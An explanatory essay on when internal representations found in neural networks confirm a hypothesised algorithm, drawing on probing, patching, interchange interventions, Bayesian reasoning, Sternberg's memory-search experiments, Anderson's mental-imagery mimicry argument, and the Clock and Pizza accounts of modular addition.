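# When finding an internal representation confirms a hypothesized algorithm in a neural network

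## What it means to say that a system runs a particular algorithm

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines the numbers inside a trained neural network to try to work out how it produces its outputs. Developers choose the network's design and training process, but they don't write the procedure it follows. That procedure comes from training, which adjusts millions or billions of numerical settings, so researchers have to recover it afterwards. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes what a network learns as a set of algorithms, which turn an input into an output through a series of steps.

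Much of this work concludes that a network runs an algorithm A because the network encodes some quantity X, which A would need as an intermediate step in solving the network's task. For example, suppose a network can add three numbers, and some value inside it rises and falls with the sum of the first two. Adding the numbers from left to right requires that partial sum, so finding it suggests, but does not establish, that the network adds from left to right.

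Finding a partial sum inside a network does not prove that the network runs the hypothesized algorithm, even if that algorithm requires one. A different algorithm might need the same partial sum, or the partial sum might be a by-product that nothing later in the network depends on. The network might also use it only to estimate the rough size of the answer, while computing the exact digits elsewhere. The finding is still some evidence for the algorithm, but it is hard to say how much.

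Psychologists have faced this problem for much longer. They cannot observe mental processes directly, so they infer them from reaction times, spoken reports and eye movements, and they have disagreed for decades about which of those inferences work. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, apply a distinction from cognitive science to networks, separating what a network represents from what operations it performs on those representations. "Representation" in this loose sense means any internal state that varies systematically with some quantity. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, prefer a stricter philosophical usage, in which a representation must also have the function of carrying that information and so of driving behavior, which rules out idle by-products. The loose usage is more useful here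 because it leaves open whether the state has that function, which researchers need to test.

### One function, many algorithms

A mathematical function pairs inputs with outputs, such as (1, 2, 3) with 6. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for computing the output from the input. The neuroscientist David Marr built this distinction into a scheme of three levels, which *Using the Tools of Cognitive Science to Understand Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI. The computational level is the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level is the representations and steps it uses to solve it, and the implementation level is the physical parts that carry out those steps. One of Marr's examples was a cash register. At the computational level, the register does addition, and the laws of arithmetic explain why the total does not depend on the order in which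 the cashier enters the items. At the algorithmic level, it might hold prices as decimal digits and carry from right to left, or work in binary. At the implementation level, it could use gears or a chip.

Cognitive scientists mark the difference between the top two levels by distinguishing weak from strong equivalence. *Mind Body World* (Dawson, 2013) calls two systems *weakly equivalent* if they compute the same input-output function, whatever happens inside them. *Strong equivalence*, a notion Dawson takes from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, also requires that they use the same algorithm and run it on the same architecture, meaning the same stock of basic operations. Infinitely many algorithms compute any given function, if only because one can always add pointless steps, so a perfect test score establishes only weak equivalence.

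Buller's *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* counts two procedures as strongly equivalent only if their intermediate states match one to one and succeed each other in the same way. Buller discusses an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan, in which a computer returns 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for the inputs 1 to 5, and then 126 for the input 6. One hypothesis is that it computes (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n, but the programmer reports that the last step is + (2n − n). The outputs agree for every n, and Flanagan was inclined to accept both descriptions as explanations of the computer's behavior. Buller objects that they disagree about a matter of fact, since a computer that doubles n and then subtracts n passes through states that a computer simply adding n never enters.

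Buller is right that there is a fact to find, but whether that fact means there are two algorithms depends on what counts as a single step. According to LibreTexts' *Implementing Architectures*, the architecture settles this because it supplies the primitive operations from which algorithms are built. Marr (1982), in *Vision*, also grants that the algorithm depends partly on the hardware. This does not help much with neural networks, whose primitive operations are multiplications and additions. If each of those counts as a step, two networks that started training from different random weights will almost never run the same algorithm. Davies and Khakzar point out that without further interpretation, one can only call the network's whole calculation "the algorithm", which is true but uninformative.

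So researchers choose a coarser level of detail, and a claim about an algorithm means little until they specify that level. For example, the claim that a network computes a + b before it uses c specifies an intermediate value and an order of steps that researchers can test for. The claim that a network "adds the way people do" cannot be tested until someone spells out the steps.

### Reading and changing the numbers inside

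A neural network performs a calculation on lists of numbers in stages called layers. A text such as "1+2+3=" enters as several lists, one for each token (a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a symbol). A typical layer multiplies the incoming numbers by *weights*, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers a layer produces are its *activations*, which change with the input.

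In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, layers also contain *attention*, a step that moves information between tokens. At the "=" sign, for instance, attention weights each earlier token by importance and adds in a weighted mix of what the network holds at those tokens. Without attention, the position where the answer appears would have no access to the digits. Unlike neuroscientists studying a brain, researchers can record all these numbers and overwrite any of them.

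The simplest tool for recording is a *probe*, a small model that researchers train to predict some property from the activations alone. Davies and Khakzar give the example of a probe for parts of speech, which should return determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun from the activations for "The cat meows for dinner". If the probe succeeds on examples outside its training set, the property is *decodable*, which shows only that an outside observer can extract it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, warns that activations can hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that later stages never use. Van Bree (2023), in *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience*, gives the example of a speedometer's pointer, which predicts a car's speed very well but does nothing to make the car move.

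*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) shows the problem in a network small enough to work through by hand, with three input numbers and three internal units. The first unit holds the sum of the first two numbers, the second holds the sum of all three, and the third holds the third number. On the input (1, 2, 3), the units hold 3, 6 and 3. The output copies the second unit and ignores the other two. A probe will find the sum of the first two numbers with perfect accuracy, even though the network adds all three numbers in a single step.

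To learn whether a value matters, researchers have to change it. *Ablation* removes a component or replaces its output with something uninformative, such as zero or its average value. If performance collapses, the component mattered, but researchers still don't know what it did. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, base their proposed standards for the field partly on this distinction between causal relevance and causal role. They also stress that an ablation disturbs more than its target. When researchers briefly silence one song region in a zebra finch's brain, the singing breaks down at once, yet the bird recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The difference arises because the sudden silencing also upsets regions downstream. In neural networks, ablation can instead understate a component's importance, because later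 components partly make up for the missing one and its removal looks harmless.

*Activation patching* is less disruptive because it uses values the network itself produced. Researchers run the network on one input, save some of its activations, and paste them into a run on another input. The change in the output shows what difference the pasted values make.

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, used all three tools on one network. They trained small transformers to convert numbers between bases. Given a number N, a base B and a digit position D, the network must return the digit at that position. For example, 255 in base 16 has the digit 15 at both position 0 and position 1. The textbook method is to compute B^D, divide N by it, round down, and take the remainder after division by B. The networks got 99.83% of new combinations right, and probes found the textbook method's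 intermediate values at the token for D. On the R² scale, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, the probes scored 1.00 for B^D and 0.96 for the quotient N/B^D. Someone who accepts the inference from X to A would conclude from these results that the networks run the textbook method.

Darade and Thorat then blocked the attention that carries information from the D token to the answer. Blocking it in the last six of ten layers left accuracy at 99.75%, while blocking it in the first two cut accuracy to 73%. This was odd because the quotient was easiest to decode slightly later than the point where the network was most sensitive to blocking. They next patched the route, replacing what the answer received from the D token with what it would have received for a different problem. If the route carried a quotient, changing N or B in the other problem should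 have changed the answer, but it never did. When the other problem differed only in D, the network gave that problem's answer 99.84% of the time, so the digit position was the only information carried by the route that affected the answer.

This refutes the claim that the network does the division at the D token and uses the result for its answer. The quotient can be decoded there, which made the textbook method look so plausible, but the answer did not draw on it. The network could still compute something like a quotient later, at the answer tokens. A search for the connections that contribute most to the answer suggested that information about N, B and D reaches those tokens by mostly separate paths.

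A failed probe can also mislead, because the network may use information that the probe doesn't recover. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in the middle layers of image networks that count objects, patching activations changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. Late in the network, probes could decode the count from activations at the parts of the image that contained the objects, but patching those activations no longer affected the answer.

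### Swapping in a value and predicting the result

Patching is a much stronger test when the hypothesized algorithm predicts what the patched network should output. Geiger and colleagues call such an experiment an *interchange intervention*. For example, one hypothesis might be that a network adds a, b and c by computing S = a + b and then S + c. On the input (1, 2, 3), the algorithm gets S = 3 and returns 6. On (4, 5, 6), it gets S = 9. If we run it on (1, 2, 3) again but overwrite S with 9, it returns 9 + 3 = 12, which is not the sum of either input.

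The experimenter then does the same to the network, saving the activations where S is supposedly represented while the network processes (4, 5, 6) and pasting them into the run on (1, 2, 3). The hypothesis predicts an output of 12. An output of 6 means that the activations there don't affect the output, as with the partial sum in Geiger and colleagues' three-unit network.

A single output of 12 doesn't show which two numbers the network adds first, though. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 larger than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so replacing any two of them adds 6 to the total. A network that first computes b + c would therefore also return 12. Taking the new value from (7, 5, 4) instead gives a different output for each pair.

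| What the patched place contributes to the output | Output on (1, 2, 3) after a swap from (4, 5, 6) | Output on (1, 2, 3) after a swap from (7, 5, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 15 |
| b + c | 12 | 10 |
| a + c | 12 | 13 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 16 |
| nothing | 6 | 6 |

Geiger and colleagues therefore require a match on every pair of inputs. If every intermediate variable also matches, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network, meaning that its variables correspond to places in the network and changing a variable has the same effect as changing the corresponding place. Real networks rarely match perfectly, so researchers report *interchange-intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

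In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) tested this hypothesis on GPT-2 small, an early language model that they had trained further until it added three numbers perfectly. In the first four layers, the network still represented the three numbers separately. By the last layer, only the full sum remained. In the layers between, "a + b, then c" described the network better than the other two orders, probably because a transformer of this kind, at the second number, can use the first but not the third. But the description was only partly accurate. The network seemed to hold different partial results for different inputs, with no clear point at which it had added two numbers but not yet the third.

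One hypothesis, that the network computes a + b + c all at once, did score perfectly at every layer. Pîslar and colleagues call it trivial. It posits no intermediate step, so it could hardly have failed. High accuracy is strong evidence for an algorithm only if the algorithm makes predictions that could have failed and the search for matching places in the network was constrained, since flexible enough searches have found matches even in untrained networks.

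### How much a finding confirms

Bayes' rule gives a way to put numbers on this. Take two rival algorithms, A and B. Ask how probable the finding would be if the network ran A, and how probable it would be if the network ran B. The first probability divided by the second is the *likelihood ratio*, and it tells us how far to move:

odds of A against B after the finding = odds before × P(finding | A) / P(finding | B)

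Suppose algorithms A and B are the only candidates and are equally likely, and a probe then finds X. A needs X, so the probability of a successful probe under A might be 0.95. B also uses X or produces it as a by-product, so the probability under B might be 0.90. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, and confidence in A rises from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. If a swap instead produces a result with probability 0.8 under A and 0.1 under B, the ratio is 8, and confidence in A rises from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%.

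The swap result is better evidence than the probe result, even though A predicted the probe result more strongly, because B predicted the swap result so badly. It would take 39 independent findings like the probe result to match that one swap, and probing ten layers of one network for the same quantity gives far fewer than ten independent findings.

Buller holds a similar but non-quantitative view that data count as evidence for a theory only if they favor it over at least one competitor. Buller admits to having no argument for this. If the list of competing theories is complete, Bayes' rule provides an argument, because a finding that is equally probable under all of them does not change the probability of any.

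Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, but controls can help estimate them. Darade and Thorat also probed their networks before training and found that the textbook's intermediate values were already substantially decodable, in some cases almost as well as after training. An untrained network has learned no method for the task, so a probe must be fairly likely to succeed even when A is absent. The improvement from training is a somewhat better guide. For B^D, training closed 98% of the gap between the starting score and a perfect one, but this shows only that training favored the quantity, which several algorithms might use.

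The same result may also support rival algorithms that nobody has thought of. If an algorithm C predicts the swap result as strongly as A does, and A, B and C start out equally likely, the result raises both A and C from 33% to 47%. Repeating the experiment will eventually eliminate B, but it can never raise A above 50%. Only a test on which A and C predict different results can separate them, and for some kinds of data no such test exists. Mathematical psychologists have proved, for example, that quite different mental processes can predict exactly the same reaction times.

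## Reaction times in memory search and mental rotation

The best-known case of such mimicry concerns memory. In *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, Sternberg (1966) asked how people check whether an item is among a few they have just memorized. Eight students saw between one and six different digits, one at a time. After a two-second delay and a warning signal, a test digit appeared. The students pulled one lever if they had just memorized that digit and another if they hadn't, as fast as they could without making mistakes. They pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3% of trials, so the interesting measurement was their reaction time.

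Each extra digit in memory added about 38 ms to the average reaction time, which rose almost exactly linearly from about 435 ms for one digit to 625 ms for six. In a second experiment, six students kept the same set of one, two or four digits in mind for a long run of trials, and the slope was nearly the same.

Sternberg inferred a *serial* search, in which people compare the test digit with the memorized digits one at a time, taking 38 ms per comparison. The other 400 ms or so of the reaction time covered everything else, such as perceiving the test digit and pulling the lever. People can silently name digits only about a quarter as fast as this rate of about 26 comparisons per second, so the search was probably not the silent rehearsal that the students reported doing.

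The lines for "yes" and "no" answers were about equally steep. For sets of two to six digits in the first experiment, their slopes differed by 3.1 ms, with a standard error of 3.2 ms. If the search stopped when it found a match, the "yes" line should have been half as steep as the "no" line, at about 19 ms per digit. This is because a person has to check all s digits in memory to answer "no", but a match turns up after (s + 1)/2 comparisons on average. Sternberg concluded that the search is *exhaustive*, meaning that it runs through the whole list even after finding a match. An exhaustive search could save time if finding out whether a match has occurred is slow and interrupts the search, since it would then be quicker to check once, at the end.

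Sternberg also considered a *parallel* search, in which all the comparisons start at once and the person responds when the slowest one ends. If comparison times vary at random, the slowest tends to take longer when there are more comparisons. Reaction time therefore also rises with the number of digits, but each digit adds less than the one before. For one common distribution of times with an average of 38 ms, the second digit adds 19 ms, the third about 13 ms and the fourth less than 10 ms. Sternberg calculated the largest increase that any parallel search with independent comparisons could produce, and the students' times rose by more than that.

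### A parallel search with the same reaction times

That calculation assumes that each comparison runs at the same speed no matter how many others are running. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, calls this *unlimited capacity* and points out that Sternberg's result does not rule out limited-capacity parallel searches. Around 1970, several theorists, including Townsend, showed that such a search can produce exactly the straight line that Sternberg found.

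To see how, suppose that the comparisons share a fixed total rate v, divided equally among the items that are still unfinished. Suppose also that an unfinished comparison is no more likely to end in the next millisecond for having already run a long time, so that only its current rate matters. With n items, each comparison runs at the rate v/n. The rate at which any one of them finishes is n × v/n = v, so the first one finishes after 1/v on average. The other n − 1 items now divide v between them, and each speeds up to v/(n − 1). Their combined rate is still v, so the next one finishes after another 1/v. The same thing happens until no items are left:

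average total time = 1/v + 1/v + … + 1/v = n/v

A serial search that takes 1/v per comparison also takes n/v. With 1/v = 38 ms and four digits in memory, the parallel search goes like this:

| Unfinished comparisons | Average time each would need at its current rate | Average wait until one finishes | Average time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 152 ms | 38 ms | 38 ms |
| 3 | 114 ms | 38 ms | 76 ms |
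| 2 | 76 ms | 38 ms | 114 ms |
| 1 | 38 ms | 38 ms | 152 ms |

The serial search also takes 4 × 38 = 152 ms. If its comparison times vary in the same random way, the two searches predict the same proportion of responses at every speed, as well as the same average. The likelihood ratio between them is then exactly 1, and no number of extra trials in Sternberg's experiment could distinguish them. The equal slopes for "yes" and "no" can't distinguish them either, because they bear on whether the search runs to the end, and a parallel search can do that too.

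Townsend stresses that this equivalence is between the mathematical descriptions, for a particular kind of experiment. A machine that works on four items at once still does something physically different from a machine that works on one at a time. The two searches are weakly equivalent in the previous section's sense, and they are different algorithms even though their answers and timing match.

The straight line does show that capacity is limited in some way. A flat line would have been more informative, because a serial search could produce one only if each comparison sped up in proportion to the number of items, which is hard to believe. Even so, two decades after these results, Townsend found that psychologists still treated a rising line as a sign of serial search, often because they considered that the simpler explanation. Townsend doubted that it was. With practice, for example, some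 rising lines become nearly flat. To explain this, a theory of parallel search only has to assume that capacity increases, while a theory of serial search has to assume that the search becomes a different kind of process.

### Slowing two comparisons separately

One way to tell the searches apart is to keep the number of items fixed and change how long each comparison takes. Sternberg introduced a version of this method in 1969, and Townsend and others extended it to parallel searches. The extended method later became known as *systems factorial technology*.

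The simplest design has two comparisons, each of which the experimenter can make fast or slow without affecting the other. That gives four conditions. If RT(slow, fast) is the average reaction time when only the first comparison is slow, the *mean interaction contrast* is:

[RT(slow, slow) − RT(slow, fast)] − [RT(fast, slow) − RT(fast, fast)]

The contrast measures whether slowing the second comparison costs more, or less, when the first is already slow. For illustration, suppose that a fast comparison takes exactly 100 ms and a slow one 150 ms:

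| Type of search | Both slow | Only first slow | Only second slow | Both fast | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial, exhaustive | 300 | 250 | 250 | 200 | 0 |
| Parallel, exhaustive | 150 | 150 | 150 | 100 | −50 |
| Parallel, stops at the first to finish | 150 | 100 | 100 | 100 | +50 |

In a serial search the times add up, so slowing one comparison adds the same 50 ms however long the other takes. An exhaustive parallel search ends when the slower comparison does, so slowing the second one adds no time if the first is already that slow. A *self-terminating* parallel search, which can stop early, ends here when the faster comparison does, so it takes longer only if both are slow. Real comparison times vary, but Townsend reports proofs that the signs stay the same for independent parallel processes, whatever the distribution of times.

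The contrast can't rule out the parallel search in the previous section if the two comparisons share a fixed capacity and the slower one gets all of it once the other finishes. If each comparison would take 100 or 150 ms with the whole capacity, the four conditions take 300, 250, 250 and 200 ms, exactly as in a serial search, because dividing the capacity differently doesn't change when all the work is done. This search breaks the rule that slowing one comparison must not affect the other, since a slower comparison takes longer to free its capacity. So a contrast of zero favors a serial search only if that rule holds. A negative contrast is better evidence, because neither a serial search nor this kind of sharing predicts it.

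Townsend and the psychologist Mario Fifić applied the method to Sternberg's task in 2004. Five people memorized two nonsense words and then saw a test word. The experimenters controlled the speed of each comparison by varying how similar the words sounded. People take longer to tell NAL from MAL than from VAS, for instance. The experimenters analyzed only the trials on which the right answer was "no", since people then have to check both words. The delay before the test word was either 0.7 or 2 seconds.

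The five people did not all search the same way. One had a contrast statistically indistinguishable from zero at both delays, as a serial search predicts. Another had clearly negative contrasts at the two delays, −37 and −43 ms, as an exhaustive parallel search predicts. The other three looked serial at the short delay and parallel at the long one, the reverse of what some earlier researchers had suggested. If Townsend and Fifić had averaged the five people's results, the contrast would have been near zero, and they would have concluded that people search serially.

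The negative contrasts are stronger evidence than the zeros. In the five conditions that looked serial, the contrasts were not detectably different from zero, but the statistical test had little power, so some of them could be slightly negative. Townsend and Fifić also computed the same contrast at every point in the distribution of reaction times. A serial search should produce a curve that dips below zero and then rises above it by an equal area, while an exhaustive parallel search should produce one that stays below zero. The curves mostly agreed with the original contrasts, which makes the serial cases more convincing, although a parallel search that shares capacity perfectly would also produce the serial curve.

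A summary from Townsend's laboratory, Indiana University's *short term processing*, concludes that "some observers really are serial whereas others are strongly parallel". The evidence for this is limited to five people and two-word lists. The laboratory has since extended the theory to any number of processes and to trials with errors, according to Indiana University's *all publications*. Emory University's *Scanning Short-Term Memory* reports that Sternberg, in a review 50 years after the original experiment, still judged serial exhaustive search the best explanation. That may well be true for the original procedure, but the straight line alone does not establish it.

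### Rotating pictures or descriptions

Psychologists disagree about the order of the steps in memory search. They have argued just as long about what kind of representation such steps work on, and the main evidence again came from reaction times. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of objects made of cubes and asked whether the two objects had the same shape. When the shapes matched, the time people took to say so rose linearly with the angle between the objects, from about one second at 0 degrees to four seconds or more at 180 degrees.

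Many psychologists took this as evidence that people rotate a mental picture of one object through the intermediate angles until it lines up with the other. People do report something like this, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* warns that "mental imagery" can mean either the conscious experience of seeming to see something or a hypothetical picture-like representation. The debate was over the representation, since hardly anyone denied the experience.

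Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, described the two positions, that mental images are represented as pictures or as *propositions*. A picture, in Anderson's sense, is an array that preserves spatial layout, such as a grid of filled and empty squares. Propositions are abstract statements that can be true or false, such as "this line is twice as long as that one". Anderson had earlier argued for propositions, but now held that behavior alone could not decide between the two.

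Stephen Kosslyn and James Pomerantz, who favored images, had objected that a description should be easy to rotate by 180 degrees, because one could swap "left" with "right" and "up" with "down". A 45-degree rotation would require more complicated changes, yet people are slower at 180 degrees. Anderson replied that nothing about a picture makes it rotate gradually either. A computer can calculate a 180-degree rotation of an array as easily as a 10-degree one. Rotation in small steps is an assumption about the process, and theorists can add it to a description as easily as to a picture.

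Anderson turned this reply into a general argument. A theory of representation predicts nothing until it includes processes that use the representation. Take a picture theory with three of them:

- E encodes what a person sees as an internal picture.
- T transforms one picture into another, for example by a small rotation.
- D turns a picture into a response.

Now let f translate each picture into a description, without loss, so that f⁻¹ can translate it back. A rival theory can then use these processes:

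- E* applies E and then f.
- T* applies f⁻¹, then T, then f.
- D* applies f⁻¹ and then D.

Whenever the picture theory posits a picture I, its rival posits the description f(I). If an operation T in the picture theory turns I into J, the rival has an operation T* that turns f(I) into f(J). The two theories therefore posit corresponding states and predict the same response. Anderson also assumes that the rival's operations can be fast enough for each step to take as long as it does in the picture theory, so that the reaction times match too.

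The rival seems to rebuild the picture at every step, and Anderson admits that there would be good reason to reject it if it were the simplest rival available. But the proof shows only that at least one rival exists, and there may be a simpler one. Anderson gives the example of a task in which people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or mirror-reversed. In a picture theory, the mind stores the letter as a grid of ones and zeros and recalculates the grid for each small turn. In a propositional theory, it stores a list of the letter's lines, their lengths, the angles between them and the angles that give the letter's orientation. It can then rotate the letter without building a grid, by changing only the orientation angles a little at a time. If each step is 10 degrees, turning a letter by 90 degrees takes 9 steps in both theories, and turning it by 180 takes 18.

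This is a different kind of mimicry from Townsend's. A parallel search and a serial search go through different steps, whereas Anderson's two theories go through matching steps and differ in the format of what they operate on. By Buller's standard of matching intermediate states, they even count as strongly equivalent. Anderson accepted something close to this, saying that at a useful level of abstraction, systems with different representations need not behave differently. The rotation times could therefore be good evidence that people pass through intermediate orientations, and still say almost nothing about whether those orientations are pictures. (Networks that do modular addition raise the reverse problem, with rival algorithms built on one circular representation.)

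Some findings were harder for Anderson to explain. In one experiment, people recognized polygons with 24 points as quickly as polygons with 6, which suggested that they matched whole shapes at once. If only visual information can be matched this way, it is hard to see how visual and verbal information could share one abstract code. Anderson questioned the experiment because the incorrect versions of the complex polygons had more points out of place, so people could have caught them while checking a smaller share of the shape.

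### Replies to Anderson

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, argued that Anderson's theorem did not support his conclusion and accused him of five fallacies. These included assuming that an invertible function links the states of rival theories, and inferring that propositional theories deserve equal credibility because they can account for the same data.

The objection about invertible functions seems to me the most important of these, since the proof depends on f losing no information. Suppose a description records the lines of a letter but not their thickness. The original picture can't be recovered from that description, so a test of whether people remember thickness could tell the theories apart. Anderson had stated that f must be invertible and granted that this excludes some representations. The disagreement is over how many of the theories psychologists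 care about meet this condition. Thickness can be added to the description after the test, but that produces a different theory, which had not predicted the result beforehand.

Zenon Pylyshyn, a leading critic of mental pictures, also rejected Anderson's conclusion in 1979. In related work the next year, he argued that theorists need independent evidence that the mind has the basic operations they propose, and that those operations stay fixed when a person's goals and beliefs change. This requirement would limit the compensating processes that Anderson's argument allows. It also gave Pylyshyn an argument against the picture theory. People know that a real rotating object has to pass through the intermediate angles, and they may reproduce that timing because they take the task to be imagining a real rotation. If telling them something different about the object changed how long they took,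 the timing would reflect what they knew rather than a fixed property of a mental picture.

Anderson answered both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979), but had already narrowed the claim in the 1978 paper in ways relevant to their objections. There, Anderson allowed that simplicity and efficiency might show whether people use one code or two, even if they could not reveal what each code is like. Anderson also denied that the argument makes theories untestable, because most combinations of representation and process predict the wrong behavior, and an experiment that refutes one also refutes all its exact mimics. I think Anderson is right about this limited claim. Behavioral experiments test a representation and a process together, so anyone who takes the results as evidence for the representation has to justify the process separately.

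### Evidence from the brain

Anderson made an exception for "decisive physiological data". If researchers saw a grid of activity in the brain laid out like the object a person was imagining, it would be unreasonable to keep doubting the picture theory. Anderson thought such a discovery was unlikely. The evidence at the time came mostly from differences between the brain's two halves, such as the right half's apparent advantage on spatial tasks, and these differences are weak evidence about the format of a representation.

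Later brain scans found something closer to that grid than Anderson expected. The primary visual cortex, an early stage of visual processing, maps the visual field, so that neighboring places in the scene mostly activate neighboring places in the brain. In 1995 Kosslyn's group reported that this area became active when people closed their eyes and imagined objects, and that the activity shifted location with the imagined size of the object, much as it does when people see objects of different sizes.

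Such a scan is only equivalent to a successful probe, so Kosslyn's group also tried an intervention. In 1999 they used magnetic pulses to disrupt activity in the same region, and people became slower at comparing patterns of stripes from memory. This is evidence that the region matters for that task, though it has the same limits as an ablation in a network.

Some patients with severe damage to the primary visual cortex can still form vivid mental images, so imagery does not always seem to need that map. In brain scans, mental rotation most consistently activates the parietal cortex, which handles spatial relations and movement. The brain evidence has made it much more plausible that some imagery uses spatially organized representations, but it has not shown that people solve Shepard and Metzler's task by rotating such a representation.

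## Modular addition: one circular representation, several proposed algorithms

Small neural networks that do *modular addition* present the reverse of Anderson's problem. Researchers mostly agree that the networks represent numbers as points on circles, but disagree about how the networks use these circles to add.

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 10 + 3 = 13 and the hours start again after 12. In general, a + b modulo p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p.

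Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task with p = 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. The network quickly memorized the training pairs but did badly on the test pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement known as *grokking*. Memorization can't explain success on pairs outside the training set, so the network must have learned some general method.

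### Numbers on a circle

The network starts by looking up a list of 128 learned values for each input number, called the number's *embedding*. Nothing in the network's design specifies that 5 comes between 4 and 6. After training, though, the embeddings consist mostly of a few circles. On each circle, the number a sits at the point

(cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/p

The whole number k is the circle's *frequency*, or how many places around the circle each number is from the one before it. On a 12-hour clock face with k = 1, the numbers are in their usual order. With k = 5, 1 is at the 5 o'clock position and 2 is at the 10 o'clock position. Nanda and colleagues' network mainly used five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

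Not every network that learns modular addition develops this circular structure, which *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls a "robust empirical regularity" across studies of the task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many one-layer transformers to perfect accuracy, and only 34% met a strict criterion for circular embeddings. Among transformers with two to four layers, 6% to 12% did. Some of the other networks had embeddings that formed lines or complicated three-dimensional curves. Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of those networks for later work, and the dispute is about the networks with circular embeddings.

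### The Clock

Nanda and colleagues concluded that their network adds angles, a method that Zhong and colleagues later named the *Clock*. On one circle it has three steps:

1. Place a and b on the circle, at the angles wa and wb.
2. Combine their coordinates into those of a point at the angle w(a + b):
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
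3. Give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)).

These scores are called *logits*, and the network's answer is the candidate with the highest logit. A cosine is largest at an angle of zero, so the right answer scores 1 and the others score lower.

For 10 + 3 on a 12-hour face, the angles are 300° and 90°. Step 2 gives the point (0.87, 0.50), which is at 30°, or 1 o'clock. For 6 + 7, the angles are 180° and 210°, and step 2 gives the same point.

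One circle would be enough in principle, but some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. On Nanda and colleagues' circle with frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. On the circle with frequency 35, the same answer scores −0.990. The network adds up the scores from all its circles, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

Step 2 is the hard one because it multiplies a value that depends on a by one that depends on b, whereas an ordinary layer only multiplies its inputs by fixed weights. Attention can do this multiplication because the weights it assigns to the two numbers depend on the numbers themselves.

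Nanda and colleagues offered several kinds of evidence for the Clock. The weights that map the network's neurons to output scores lie almost entirely along ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along those directions, cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explain 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activations. A weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies explains 95% of the variance in the 1.4 million output scores.

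They then ablated parts of the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss, a measure of error. Removing everything except those frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise left over from memorization. Four more training runs gave similar results with different frequencies.

### The Pizza

Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers trained with p = 59. Model B had ordinary attention, like Nanda and colleagues' network. Model A had *constant attention*, which gives the two numbers the same fixed weights on every input and so cannot multiply one by the other. Both models learned circles and both answered perfectly. They concluded that Model A uses a different method, which they named the *Pizza*:

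1. Place a and b on the circle, exactly as in the Clock.
2. Take the midpoint between the two points. It lies inside the circle, at a distance of |cos(w(a − b)/2)| from the center.
3. Double the midpoint's angle, keep its distance from the center, and score each candidate as in the Clock.

The two methods therefore give each candidate c these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

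Doubling the angle is necessary because pairs with the same answer can have midpoints on opposite sides of the center. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is at 15°, and the midpoint of 6 and 7 is at 195°. Doubling gives 30° and 390°, which both point to 1 o'clock. The midpoints for a given answer all lie on one line through the center, and the regions nearest to each line look like slices of a pizza.

A network can double an angle t without multiplying its inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. Absolute values are easy to compute with the *ReLU*, which replaces negative numbers with zero, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Zhong and colleagues found a more elaborate version of this trick in the weights of a related network without attention, where 44 neurons together approximated cos 2t for one circle.

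| Sum on a 12-hour face | Clock's point after step 2 | Pizza's midpoint | Clock's score for the right answer | Pizza's score for the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 3 = 1 | (0.87, 0.50) | (0.25, 0.07) | 1 | 0.26 |
| 6 + 7 = 1 | (0.87, 0.50) | (−0.93, −0.25) | 1 | 0.97 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | (−0.50, −0.87) | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows where the Pizza algorithm fails. Since 1 and 7 are opposite each other, their midpoint is the center of the circle. The pairs (2, 8) and (3, 9) have the same midpoint, although all three sums are different. The algorithm gives every candidate answer a score of zero for these pairs, so the scores don't identify the correct one.

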